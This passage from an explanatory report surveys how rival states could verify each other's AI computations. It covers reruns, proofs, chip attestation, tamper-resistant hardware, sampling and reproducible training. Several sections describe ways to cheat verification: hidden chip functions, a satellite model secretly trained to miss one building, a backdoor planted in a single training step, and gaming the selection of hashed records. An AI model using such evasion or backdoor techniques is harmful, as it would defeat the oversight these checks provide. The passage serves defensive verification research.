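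A proof also doesn't show which chips did the work. As Song notes, it shows that the provider has a record of a correct computation, and the provider could have produced that record anywhere. A state could use its declared data centre for something forbidden and compute the declared answers and their proofs elsewhere. An exact rerun of ordinary floating-point kernels can sometimes expose hidden work that changed the batch size, but the integer results that a proof covers don't depend on the batch, so a proof can't expose hidden work this way.

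A proof also does not guarantee that the answer is right. The classifier would miss the 3.2-megawatt data centre even with a valid proof of its run.

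## Hardware attestation when rivals distrust the chip maker

With hardware attestation, the verifier would not need to rerun the computation or check a proof of it. The prover's chip uses a built-in key to sign a statement about which software it is running, and the verifier checks the signature. This takes very little computation and doesn't reveal the model's weights or customers' questions. But the verifier has to trust whoever made the chip and handled its keys.

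The technique comes from cloud computing, where a customer who rents a GPU wants to know that it is genuine and that the machine's owner can't read the customer's data. NVIDIA calls this protection confidential computing. It introduced the feature with the H100 and, according to its *Confidential AI Solutions*, now offers it on Blackwell and Rubin chips too.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

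Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, a white paper from NVIDIA, describes the procedure:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a private key into the fuses of each chip. It keeps the matching public key and, by its own account, destroys every other copy of the private one.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, and runs no other.
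3. At each full reset, the chip generates a second key for signing reports. The first key signs a certificate for the second, which is a statement that the second key belongs to this chip.
4. The verifier sends a random number of at least 128 bits.
5. The chip returns a signed report that contains this number and measurements, which are in essence hashes of its software and settings.
6. The verifier follows the certificates from the report back to NVIDIA's root certificate, and checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of them.
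7. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that GPU and driver version.

The random number prevents the prover from sending an old report. NVIDIA runs an online service for the last two steps. A verifier can also do them offline, but its list of revoked certificates may then be out of date.

The measurements cover NVIDIA's firmware and driver, not the AI model. The customer's program runs on a CPU from a company such as Intel or AMD, in a protected virtual machine that needs its own attestation. A program in that virtual machine would have to hash the model's weights and add the digest to a report. Trusting a signed claim that a certain model answered a certain question therefore requires trusting both chip makers and the program that hashed the weights.

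If every part of this chain is trustworthy, the verifier also learns which chip ran the computation, which neither a rerun nor a cryptographic proof can show.

### Who has to be honest

Suppose the United States is the prover in use B, its data centre uses NVIDIA chips, and China checks the reports. China then has to trust at least four parties.

As the designer, NVIDIA controls both the firmware and the circuits that take the measurements. A hidden function in either could make the chip report harmless software while it runs something else. Outsiders can hardly rule this out. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) describes the public information about the system as fragmented, and only one component, the driver's kernel module, is open source.

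The foundry that manufactures the chip could change the circuits without telling the designer. Researchers have demonstrated a malicious change that adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so it would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope. NVIDIA has its chips made in Taiwan, which neither Beijing nor Washington controls. Chips can also pass through a rival's territory on the way to the buyer. According to Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer. China blochează cipurile AI H200*, the US required H200 chips bound for China to pass through an American laboratory for testing, which allowed the US to charge a 25% tariff. Nothing suggests that the laboratory altered any chips, but a Chinese buyer would have to trust the American government on this.

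Whoever holds the keys could cheat without changing any hardware. Anyone with a copy of a chip's private key can sign a report about software that never ran, and anyone with the root key can certify a key that has never been inside a chip. China can't observe whether NVIDIA destroys its copies of the private keys. A buyer can't always substitute its own keys either, because NVIDIA doesn't support attestation certificates from anyone else for the separate security chips in some of its devices (NVIDIA, 2026).

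Finally, the American government could order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over a key or sign special firmware, and forbid it to talk about the order. In this example, that government is also the prover, so China would be relying on the party it wants to check.

When the US is checking China, it may be willing to trust NVIDIA's keys, but the chips are in Chinese buildings. The H100 protects against basic physical attacks, such as a device that records traffic between the chip and the processor, but Nertney lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation on current chips, and a state that owns the data centre has that access for years. Attestation with NVIDIA chips therefore gives both sides weak assurance, for different reasons, and switching to Huawei's chips would only swap their problems.

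### The H20 dispute

China has already questioned NVIDIA's honesty in public. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator, summoned the company over the H20, a chip NVIDIA had developed to comply with American export rules. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed mature technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely. The regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents, but its statement did not name the experts or describe any tests.

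NVIDIA denied the allegation. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that a spokesperson told the Associated Press the chips have no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also opposes proposals to build such controls into future chips, and compares them to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government access through stored copies of the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper Chip, and users didn't trust it. A rival could make the same complaint about attestation keys if it suspects that somebody has kept copies.

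The public evidence doesn't show that the H20 has a backdoor. But NVIDIA can't prove that it has none, because testing can't rule out every hidden function.

China may also have had commercial motives. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (12 August 2025) reported that Beijing was discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. By May 2026, China was blocking both the H20 and the more powerful H200, although Washington had approved sales. President Trump said this was because China wanted to develop its own chips (Antena 3's *Beijingul a interzis un cip Nvidia în plină vizită a lui Jensen*). Security fears and industrial policy are both reasons to favour domestic chips, so China's behaviour doesn't show which mattered more.

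The US has moved closer to requiring the tracking that China complained about. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters verify where advanced chips are. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do this. Foster said they never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't comment. Late in 2026, NVIDIA announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by the US Commerce Department (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders then agreed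 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass.

All of this is consistent with NVIDIA's denial, because a location tool that customers know about isn't a hidden means of control. The act also wouldn't let anyone switch off a diverted chip. But Foster plans a stricter bill that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it connects. Even if the denial is true of the H20, a Chinese buyer can't assume it will be true of later chips.

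### The checker's chips also come from somewhere

Rerunning the computation avoids the dispute over keys because the checker doesn't need a signature from the other side's chip. In use A, China can run the shared model on Huawei chips while the US uses NVIDIA's. A false signature or hidden function in an American chip can't change the result China gets on its own chips.

This argument depends on the checker having a chip it can trust. Suppose instead that both states use NVIDIA GPUs, and that the US has secretly arranged for the chips sold to China to lower the score of one building in Nevada. The US makes the same change in its own run, so the digests match and neither list includes the building. Comparing digests would never expose this attack. It would be difficult to carry out, though, because the chip would have to detect one image from the numbers passing through it.

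A common-mode error is a fault that affects every copy in the same way. It can be accidental, like the bug that made NVIDIA's cuBLAS drop the end of some long sums. Suppose each side's system has a 1% chance of getting a given image wrong. If the faults are independent, both systems fail on one image in 10,000, and they would still have to produce the same wrong bits to match. With a shared fault, they fail together on one image in 100, and their wrong outputs always match.

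The obvious remedy is for the two states to use different hardware. They may do so anyway, since Antena 3 reports that Morgan Stanley expects Chinese companies to supply 86% of China's AI chip market in 2030. The states would then need one of the methods described earlier for getting identical bits from different chips, such as integer arithmetic or an emulator.

Different systems can still share faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson gave 27 programmers the same specification and ran each of their programs on a million tests. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have with independent faults, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Two chip companies could likewise misread the same rounding rule. To plant backdoors in both companies' chips, an attacker would have to get into both supply chains, but these overlap.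 ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print the patterns on chips, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, according to Eastland. It is hard to see how an attacker could use a printing machine to plant a function aimed at one AI model, but design software or a purchased circuit block would offer a better opportunity.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

Software developers have faced the same problem with compilers, the programs that turn readable source code into machine code. Ken Thompson described it in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is usually written in its own language, so developers compile each new version with an older one. Thompson's malicious compiler added a secret password when it compiled the login program, and it copied its malicious code into each new version of the compiler. An attacker could then delete that code from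 the source, and every later compiled version would still contain it. Thompson warned that such code would be even harder to detect in microcode, the instructions inside a processor.

David A. Wheeler published a countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, in 2005 and extended it in his 2009 dissertation. It uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the suspect one:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler.
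2. Use the resulting program to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output, bit for bit, with the suspect compiler.

The program from the first step has different machine code from the suspect compiler because a different compiler produced it. But if neither has been tampered with, they behave the same way, since they come from the same source. Given that source as input, they should produce identical files. If the suspect contains Thompson's trap, the files differ, unless the second compiler contains a matching trap. The second compiler can have many bugs, as long as they don't affect this comparison.

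Like a rerun, the test works only if untampered programs produce identical bits. Wheeler first tried it on a small C compiler, and the results differed for harmless reasons, including leftover data in two unused bytes. He fixed these problems and got a match, then later applied the method to GCC, a much larger compiler.

If the two states run software compiled with the same compiler, a trap in it could affect both results even on different chips, and Wheeler's test would expose it. Testing chips in a similar way is less reassuring. A successful compiler test shows that a particular compiler file matches its source code, and the file doesn't change afterwards. But a chip that has matched in a million reruns may still contain a function triggered by a certain input. The states therefore have to rerun every result that matters, not just test the hardware once.

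### Old and simple chips

Wheeler also suggested using an old compiler, since its developers couldn't have planted a trap for a program that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a processor made in 2010 can't contain a function designed to recognize a model from 2026, unless someone has updated its firmware since. If the machine is offline, nobody can send it instructions over a network.

Old chips are slow, but they may be fast enough for use A. An old processor that manages ten billion operations per second would take about five and a half hours per image, using the earlier estimate of 2 × 10^14 operations per image. A hundred such processors would need 23 days for 10,000 images, and would have to load the weights from disk if the weights didn't fit in memory.

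A state short of time could rerun a random sample of the images. If a shared fault affected 5% of them, a sample of 100 would have a 99.4% chance of revealing it. But if a backdoor affected only the image of the building in Nevada, the same sample would have a 1% chance of including that image. The state should therefore use its old machines first on the places where it most suspects a hidden data centre.

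### Building a chip that both sides can trust

Another approach is to repair attestation by removing the chip maker's special position. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, in *Interim Report* (2024). Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, open-source processor, and all data to and from the chip would pass through that processor. The processor could sign claims about the work, such as the size of a training run, and block work that breaks an agreed rule. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets and permanently disable the AI chip.

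The processor would accept new firmware only if a minimum number of authorized parties had signed it, for instance two out of three, so no single company or government could change the rules. It might also require an update every three months and stop the chip without one. Two of three states could then impose a rule on the third, but requiring all three signatures would let any one state block an update that the others' chips need to keep running. Petrie and colleagues would limit the damage by letting owners return to a permanently approved set of basic rules, such as a cap on cluster size.

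The design includes a way to disable chips, which NVIDIA opposes on principle. Its proposers answer that the code would be public, that owners could compile the updates themselves, and that the processor would never contact anyone without the owner's permission. These measures address much of the distrust of the designer and the key custodian. They don't resolve distrust of the foundry, because a public design doesn't show that the finished chip matches it. Petrie and colleagues want to monitor the supply chain with random inspections, but no accepted method can prove that a finished chip has no hidden weakness. They are confident that some version of the design is feasible but uncertain how secure it would be, and they expect development to take several years. Their prototype uses off-the-shelf parts costing under $5,000 per unit and isn't meant to meet all the security requirements.

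### Doing without a shared processor

Cankaya and colleagues, who proposed hashing a data centre's traffic, want a system that works without a processor that both sides trust. Each side can then rely on its own processors and share only parts that contain no logic, such as optical splitters, which copy the light in a fibre. Both sides can test a splitter in a laboratory to confirm that it does nothing else.

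Suppose the verifier's computer, inside the prover's facility, has to report whether a rerun matched. The prover fears the computer will leak secrets, so a splitter gives the prover a copy of every message, which it compares with its own calculation. The computer could still hide information in the timing of its signals, so the prover passes each message on through its own equipment at a random moment. Because the prover could then change the message, a second splitter sends a copy of the outgoing signal back to the verifier's computer.

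The rerun needs a fast GPU that the verifier may not trust. A small, trusted computer can give the GPU only the input and withhold the prover's claimed result, so the GPU can't simply copy it. But if the prover and the GPU's maker have agreed in advance to alter the same images in the same way, their results will still match. The verifier therefore still needs different hardware for at least some of the reruns.

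Such a system also needs guards or cameras, because seals alone can't stop a state from tampering with the equipment. Unlike FlexHEG, it could use existing parts and work with AI chips already in data centres. If FlexHEG chips become available, the states could rerun a sample of the signed computations on a different kind of hardware. A mismatch would point to a fault or a false signature, and the states could investigate it before they relied on attestation alone.

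## A rerun procedure for rival states

Two states that can reproduce each other's computations must still agree on who does what and in which order. A state that answers second could copy its rival's result, and a state that picks the random numbers could pick ones that suit it.

### Use A: running the shared model

For the satellite images, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The states compare digests of the weights, the program and the full list of images.
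2. If the program uses random numbers, they draw the seed together.
3. Each state runs the model at home and publishes a commitment to its result.
4. Once both commitments are public, each state reveals its result.
5. If the results differ, the states look for the cause, image by image.

The program has to include everything that affects the output bits, such as the rounding rule and the order of addition. The states should also fix the score at which a building counts as suspect, because afterwards each would argue for a threshold that spares its own sites. They have to settle this before they draw the seed. Otherwise a state that knew the seed could try slightly different crops of the same photograph until the model failed to flag a building.

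Greedy decoding is the simplest choice, since it needs no seed. With random decoding, whoever picks the seed can search for a favourable one. In the earlier example, the model answers "no" 27% of the time, so a state that wanted a "no" would have to try about four seeds on average.

To prevent this, each state picks a random 256-bit number and publishes a hash of the number and its own name. Once both hashes are public, the states reveal their numbers, and the hash of the two numbers combined becomes the seed. A state that picks its number at random and keeps it secret until both hashes are public can be sure its rival didn't choose the seed.

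The state that reveals second still has a small advantage, because it can work out the seed before it sends its own number. If it dislikes the seed, it can blame a network failure and ask for a new draw, which raises the chance of a "no" from 27% to 47%. Using only the other state's number doesn't help, because the second state could still choose between two seeds. The agreement therefore needs a penalty that outweighs the benefit, such as treating every borderline image of the second state's territory as suspect.

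Each state's commitment to its result also includes its name and a random number, as described earlier. The result should be the root of a Merkle tree in which each leaf covers every logit for one image. Commitments don't protect against espionage. A state whose spies stole the output before the deadline could commit to it without running anything, but it would then be endorsing a list its rival had compiled.

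If the roots differ, the states exchange the leaves (320 kilobytes for 10,000 images) to see which images are in dispute. Each state reruns those images on another of its machines. A state that finds a one-off hardware error can withdraw its result without penalty. If both stand by their results, they narrow the dispute to a single multiplication and addition and publish that step.

Until the two states settle the dispute, a building should stay on the list if either run flagged it. Otherwise a state could keep its own building off the list during the dispute by reporting a false result. This rule also lets a state use a false result to list a harmless building in its rival's territory, but only until the dispute process shows that the result was false.

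### Use B: sampling a data centre's records

When one state checks another's data centre, the verifier can't repeat everything, and it isn't allowed to see the data. The procedure then has these steps:

1. The prover declares what its chips are doing and commits to the model's weights and code. It also records the conditions that an exact rerun needs, such as the software versions and batch sizes.
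2. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, hash everything that enters or leaves, and the verifier receives the hashes.
3. The verifier picks some of the records at random.
4. The prover sends the data behind them to a facility that both sides accept, which checks it against the hashes.
5. The facility reruns the computation and reports whether the result matches.

The position of the taps determines how much data they have to handle. Baker and colleagues estimate that links between individual chips carry about a terabyte per second, and tapping them would mean modifying proprietary hardware. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds.

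If a data centre only answers questions in text, its cable to the outside world carries far less data than the links between its servers. Cankaya cites OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models and handles about two trillion tokens a day. At four bytes per token, that is about 93 megabytes per second, a thousandth of the traffic between servers. A tap on the outside cable records the questions and answers but not what the chips send each other.

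The text of an answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. Cankaya therefore suggests that the prover also record a hash of one set of intermediate values, for example those in the last layer at the last token of a long text. Attention carries information from all the earlier tokens into these values, so the hash acts as a fingerprint of the whole computation. The prover should send it past the tap with the answer, so that it can't choose a different hash later.

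The verifier must not announce its choice until it has the hashes, because a prover that knew which requests would be checked could process only those honestly. The hashes shouldn't determine the choice either. If the verifier checked only records whose hash started with certain digits, for instance, the prover could change a detail in any false record that would be selected and hash it again until it escaped. Baker and colleagues describe this attack and suggest that the verifier choose blindly from the hashes. The prover has to store all its records until then, perhaps for a few days, which they estimate adds about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

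The facility also has to examine the declared code. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety. A rerun of that program would match perfectly, so the rerun alone would not reveal the switch.

A mismatch should start an inquiry, since it may have an innocent cause. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for clarification, then investigate the organization or facility concerned, then demand more intrusive checks. The verifier would call for a temporary shutdown of the chips or partial penalties only after these steps. They point to the permanent consultative commissions used in arms control as a place to discuss such findings.

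How often the states need this depends on how often honest hardware fails. Baker and colleagues cite a 2011 study that found at most one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation, and a 2015 study that found at most thirty. Even at the higher rate, a job that used 100 devices for a minute would fail about once in 20 million times. These figures leave out defective arithmetic circuits, so the true rate could be much higher.

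### Where the rerun takes place

The main proposals agree that the verifier should learn little more than whether the record was true. They differ on who controls the machines.

| Proposal | Where the rerun takes place | Who controls the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A small "trusted cluster" outside the prover's data centre | The verifier supplies and operates the chips, and the prover controls what leaves the building |
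| Harack and colleagues | A neutral data centre | Both sides build, maintain and guard it together |
| Cankaya and colleagues | A secure facility | Each side relies on its own processors and shares only parts without logic |

In the design by Baker and colleagues, the prover's guards control the outer room. They can block cables and radio signals and search people as they leave, so the verifier can bring chips it trusts without the prover having to trust them too. Harack and colleagues want neither party to have access to the data. Their facility could also run tests on the prover's model that the verifier keeps secret so that the prover can't prepare for them.

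Even a verdict can leak information. If the facility reported 3,200 separate results a day, a manipulated machine could encode up to 400 bytes in a pattern of false mismatches, enough to leak a short customer question. A single verdict for the whole day would leak at most one bit.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also propose rerunning part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They are less confident than Harack and colleagues that states would accept this. The facility would need the model's code and weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They call such a facility "a tall order" and think it may require new AI hardware or very strict security.

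Harack and colleagues expect that states could verify rules on data-centre computations after about five years of serious effort, but not today. They think the devices on the cables might take only several months to develop and install. It is harder to convince two intelligence services that a building full of computers won't leak its secrets, and the estimate for the devices is little help in judging how long that would take. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary*, a 2026 overview of the survey by Scher and Thiergart, still lists trusted computing infrastructure as a research target.

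A small part of the idea has been tried. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute ran a pilot with Anthropic and the organization OpenMined that used protected hardware for confidential AI safety tests. The participants were cooperating, so the pilot provides little evidence of how such a system would hold up against a hostile state.

### How many records to check

Suppose that a share p of the records is false and the verifier picks k records at random. Each pick misses the false records with a probability of 1 − p, so the chance of catching at least one is

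P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier checks 3,200 records, the formula gives 1 − 0.999^3,200, the 96% in Cankaya's example. The formula doesn't include the total number of records, so a larger data centre doesn't need a larger sample. The next table shows the chance of detection if the verifier checks 3,200 records every day and the prover keeps cheating at the same rate.

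| Share of false records | One day | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 62% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 9% | 69% |

Even a small share of false answers can be a large number. At 6,000 tokens per text, OpenRouter's traffic is about 330 million texts a day. If one in 100,000 were false, there would be 3,300 false answers every day, and the prover would have a 38% chance of going undetected for a month.

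The formula also assumes that the verifier picks each record independently. Cankaya gets 3,200 texts by taking 50 batches of 64. If the prover put all its false texts into one batch in 1,000, checking 50 batches would catch the prover only about 5% of the time. The verifier should therefore pick 3,200 texts from different batches. It doesn't have to rerun the other texts in those batches, because their content doesn't affect the bits.

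Records also differ in how much computing they represent. The verifier shouldn't give a job that occupied thousands of chips for a week the same chance of selection as a single customer's question. It can instead choose records with probability proportional to the computing claimed for each.

Cankaya designed the scheme for a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it is unlikely to get caught. Sampling can deter such a state from cheating that requires many false records, such as running a forbidden service under cover of a permitted one, but not from cheating that requires only one. If an agreement lets a company release a model only after the model passes a test for dangerous abilities, the prover has to falsify only the record of that test. A random sample from a service of OpenRouter's size would include any given record about once in 100,000 days.

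The verifier should therefore rerun every computation whose result decides something by itself. There are few enough of these for this to be practical, since a test with 1,000 questions of average length takes less than a third of the computing needed for the daily sample. In use A, every image can add a building to the list, so both states run all 10,000.

### What the checks cost

As mentioned earlier, Cankaya estimates that the daily sample takes about three server processors, or at least 30 with a tenfold allowance for emulation. Processing a text takes about two operations per token for each parameter that the model uses, so with 100 billion parameters and 6,000 tokens per text, the arithmetic comes to

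2 × 10^11 × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 operations

The estimate assumes a current AMD server processor running at 60% of its top speed of 27 trillion operations per second.

Cankaya also estimates that a much larger sample of 32,000 texts with 100,000 tokens each would require about 275 processors running at full speed. At 60% of full speed, it would require about 460, or 4,600 with the tenfold allowance.

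The allowance is the weakest part of the estimate. An expert interviewed for the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues gave a higher figure, about 10,000 times, for the overhead of emulating an AI chip. That figure may not use the same baseline as the allowance, but if it applied here, even the smaller sample would need about 27,000 processors.

Using GPUs of the prover's type would be much faster. At the top speed that Baker and colleagues assume, one H100 could rerun the smaller sample in about half an hour. Even at a hundredth of that speed, three GPUs could finish it in a day, though the model may need more than three to fit in memory. If the verifier doesn't trust the GPUs, it can check a few of their results with the emulator.

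### Work that nobody declared

A rerun tests only the records the prover has declared. A state could pass every check while doing forbidden work on other chips, or on the declared chips without recording it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared work as a separate problem, and point out that a cheating state will choose the route least likely to expose it. If the verifier has a 96% chance of catching false records but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the state will build a hidden data centre rather than falsify its records.

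To find hidden work on declared chips, the verifier can compare the declared work with what the chips could have done. Sensors can measure the electricity the chips use, which lets the verifier estimate the number of operations. The estimate is imprecise, and an error of 10% could hide the work of 1,000 chips in a cluster of 10,000.

The prover can also hide work by declaring an inefficient assignment of jobs to servers. In a simplified example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The prover claims to have done 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually does 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, twice as much work as it declared. The verifier can prevent this by requiring the prover to assign each job to the server that does it most efficiently.

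A prover could also hide undeclared work by overstating how much computation its declared work used. It could claim to have run the same job several times, or declare code that contains useless calculations and then skip them. The rerun would still confirm the output in both cases. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting duplicate jobs and checking the code for useless calculations.

Taps can also miss data, because they record only the cables they are attached to. A state might send data over a radio link or carry it out on a drive, so inspectors also need cameras and physical barriers. Baker and colleagues add that nobody has yet worked out how to show from recorded traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program.

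Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder limit that doesn't require access to the code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text answers but not the data that chips exchange in a large training run. The limit would also hinder permitted work with images and video, and new training methods might get around it.

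Hidden data centres are a different problem, because inspectors would have no tap or power meter there. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, because few companies can make advanced chips and a state could spread a large training run over many small sites. Inspectors could count the chips at declared sites and use cameras to check that they stay there. Chips that left the factory before the agreement would be harder to trace.

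The satellite model in use A is part of this search. Baker and colleagues regard satellite images only as a supplement, because a state could put a data centre underground or under water. But any of the people who build and supply such a site might talk. Large AI projects also involve many researchers. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could therefore reveal work that no rerun would cover, although they may become less effective as AI takes over more of the research.

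## Rerunning the training

A matching rerun of inference shows what a set of weights does with an input, but not where the weights came from. Suppose an American company trained the satellite model in use A and secretly taught it to ignore one building in Nevada. Both states would run the same weights, get the same digests and miss the same building. To rule this out, China could repeat the training with the agreed code, data and seeds, and check whether it gets the same weights.

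Each training step computes new weights w and a new optimizer state s from the old ones and a batch of data b:

(w_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = F(w_t, s_t, b_t)

Each training step starts from the result of the last, so a rounding difference in one step carries over into all later ones. Yang and colleagues note that for this reason alone, two runs with the same settings can produce meaningfully different models. Two parties that each train from scratch therefore can't compare their final weights within a tolerance. They must either get identical bits throughout or compare short segments that start from the same saved weights.

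### Why training is harder to repeat

Atomic additions are rare in inference but common in the backward pass, which computes the gradient used to update each weight. In attention, many tokens refer to the same earlier token, so many cores add to that token's part of the gradient, and in conventional kernels they do so in the order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a remedy: each core keeps its own partial sums, and a final pass adds these in a fixed order. Making cores wait for the right order takes time. According to *DASH* (2026), deterministic attention can reduce training throughput by up to 37.9%, and better scheduling makes its backward pass up to 1.28 times faster.

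The GPUs in a cluster also add up their gradients, because each one processes a different part of the batch. The order of this sum usually depends on the number of GPUs and how the network connects them. The order of the training data may depend on the number of GPUs too, since ordinary data loaders divide documents differently among 48 GPUs than among eight. Even the training schedule can depend on the cluster. The experiments in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) were repeatable bit for bit only with four GPUs, because the software used the number of GPUs to calculate how fast to lower the learning rate (the size of the weight changes). After a driver update, the training loss, which measures the model's error, changed by about 0.001.

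Long runs also break down and restart. To resume exactly, the trainer has to save the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of every random number generator. Some restarts are deliberate. When the loss jumped during DeepSeek's training, the system returned to a slightly earlier point in training and temporarily changed how it assigned tokens to parts of the model. A rerun has to make the same changes at the same steps, so the agreed program must contain the rule for making them, or the trainer must log each one.

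A hardware fault does more lasting damage in training than in inference. If a chip makes one undetected error at step 30,000, an honest trainer ends up with weights that nobody can reproduce by rerunning the training from the start. Verde's search would find the faulty step, but only after the trainer had spent weeks building on it. Repeating segments during the run would let the trainer find the error early and go back to a point before it.

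Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, adds another difficulty. One program generates the attempts and another updates the weights, and the update depends on a ratio for each token:

r = p_training / p_generation

The two probabilities should be equal if both programs use the same weights. But if rounding makes one 0.50 and the other 0.48, the ratio is 1.04, and the trainer treats the model as if it had already changed. Xin and colleagues list four projects that make the two programs agree bit for bit. One of them, described in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), also keeps the results the same when the programs split the model between different numbers of GPUs. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the SGLang team has made reinforcement learning fully reproducible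 with a project called slime.

Better kernels aren't enough to make training reproducible when the model uses live tools. A search engine may return different pages next month, so the trainer has to log every response and the checker has to replay the log. The rerun then shows what the model learned from the logged responses, but not whether the search engine really sent them. Taps on the data centre's outside cable could provide some evidence that it did, if they hashed the traffic at the time.

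### What exact training costs

The models whose training is most reproducible are still much smaller than the largest ones. DeepSeek says the kernels described earlier are deterministic in training too, and its biggest V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters. But a deterministic run on one cluster may not match a run on a rival's chips. DeepSeek also rounds some gradients up or down at random before sending them between GPUs, so an outsider would need the same random numbers to reproduce the run.

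Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, present a model a thousand times smaller that anyone can check on different hardware. They work for Gensyn, which developed RepOps and Verde. They trained the model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s. RepOps fixes the order of addition inside each GPU, and the team extended this to the sums between GPUs. They cut the training data into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens. With R GPUs, GPU r takes window r and every Rth window after it. An auditor with a single GPU takes all the windows and adds the gradients in the order the cluster used.

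The run took 27.8 days of computing and 80,957 steps. Engineering problems interrupted it, so the team completed it in seven parts. After each restart, the team repeated some steps and compared their hashes with the hashes from before the interruption. The gradient grew too large twice, and each time a fixed rule made the program skip five steps.

The following table gives the training speed on the same 48 GPUs:

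| Software | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bf16 | 1,136,000 | – |
| RepOps, bf16 | 129,100 | 8.8 times |
| RepOps, mostly 8-bit integers | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
| The same, with a hash of the full state after every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |

According to the paper, reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary training. This excludes the hashes computed at every step of the real run, which took about six seconds each. The team expects to eliminate nearly all of that time by hashing on the GPU. The model also performs worse than OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model. Donaghy and colleagues attribute this to the slow software and a limited budget, which left them with a tenth as much training data.

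An auditor can check a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor. At the speed the team measured on one server, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for a typical step and 2.4 years for the whole run. Gensyn has published the weights only after every 100th step, so checking a step in between also means repeating the steps since the last published weights. The company hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps and together cover the whole run.

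An auditor would have to check every training step to rule out tampering. Donaghy and colleagues cite research showing that a few training examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and a cheating trainer could slip these into a single step. An auditor who picked 1,000 of the 80,957 steps at random would have a 1.2% chance of checking that one.

In use A, if the satellite model needed about as much training as this one, each of the two states could repeat all of it at home in a month on 48 GPUs. They would have to draw the training seed jointly, because a state that chose it alone could train many models and pick one that missed its own building. RepOps is proprietary, so the states should also write their own software that follows the same rules for rounding and addition. Otherwise, a flaw in Gensyn's code could affect both runs.

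A verifier usually can't afford to repeat a rival's largest training runs. Scher and Thiergart propose repeating only small segments, starting from logged checkpoints, and estimate that this method is one to five years away. Checking a sample of segments can at least expose a run that is largely invented.

### Proof-of-learning and what replaced it

The idea of checking segments is older than exact training across different chips. Jia and colleagues proposed it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), partly to settle who owns a stolen model. The trainer logs checkpoints during training. The verifier starts from one of them, repeats the training up to the next and accepts the segment if the result is close enough. A thief has only the final weights, and the method was supposed to make inventing a training history for them take at least as much computing as real training.

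The tolerance made this hard to guarantee. Suppose the verifier accepts any result within a distance of 1 of the claimed checkpoint. A thief could place invented checkpoints 0.9 apart on a straight line from random weights to the stolen ones, and declare a learning rate so small that training hardly moves the weights. Every rerun would end about 0.9 from the next checkpoint and pass. To save work, the verifier also checked only the segments with the largest changes, so a cheat could focus on making those look right. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) demonstrated attacks on both weaknesses, using small image models.

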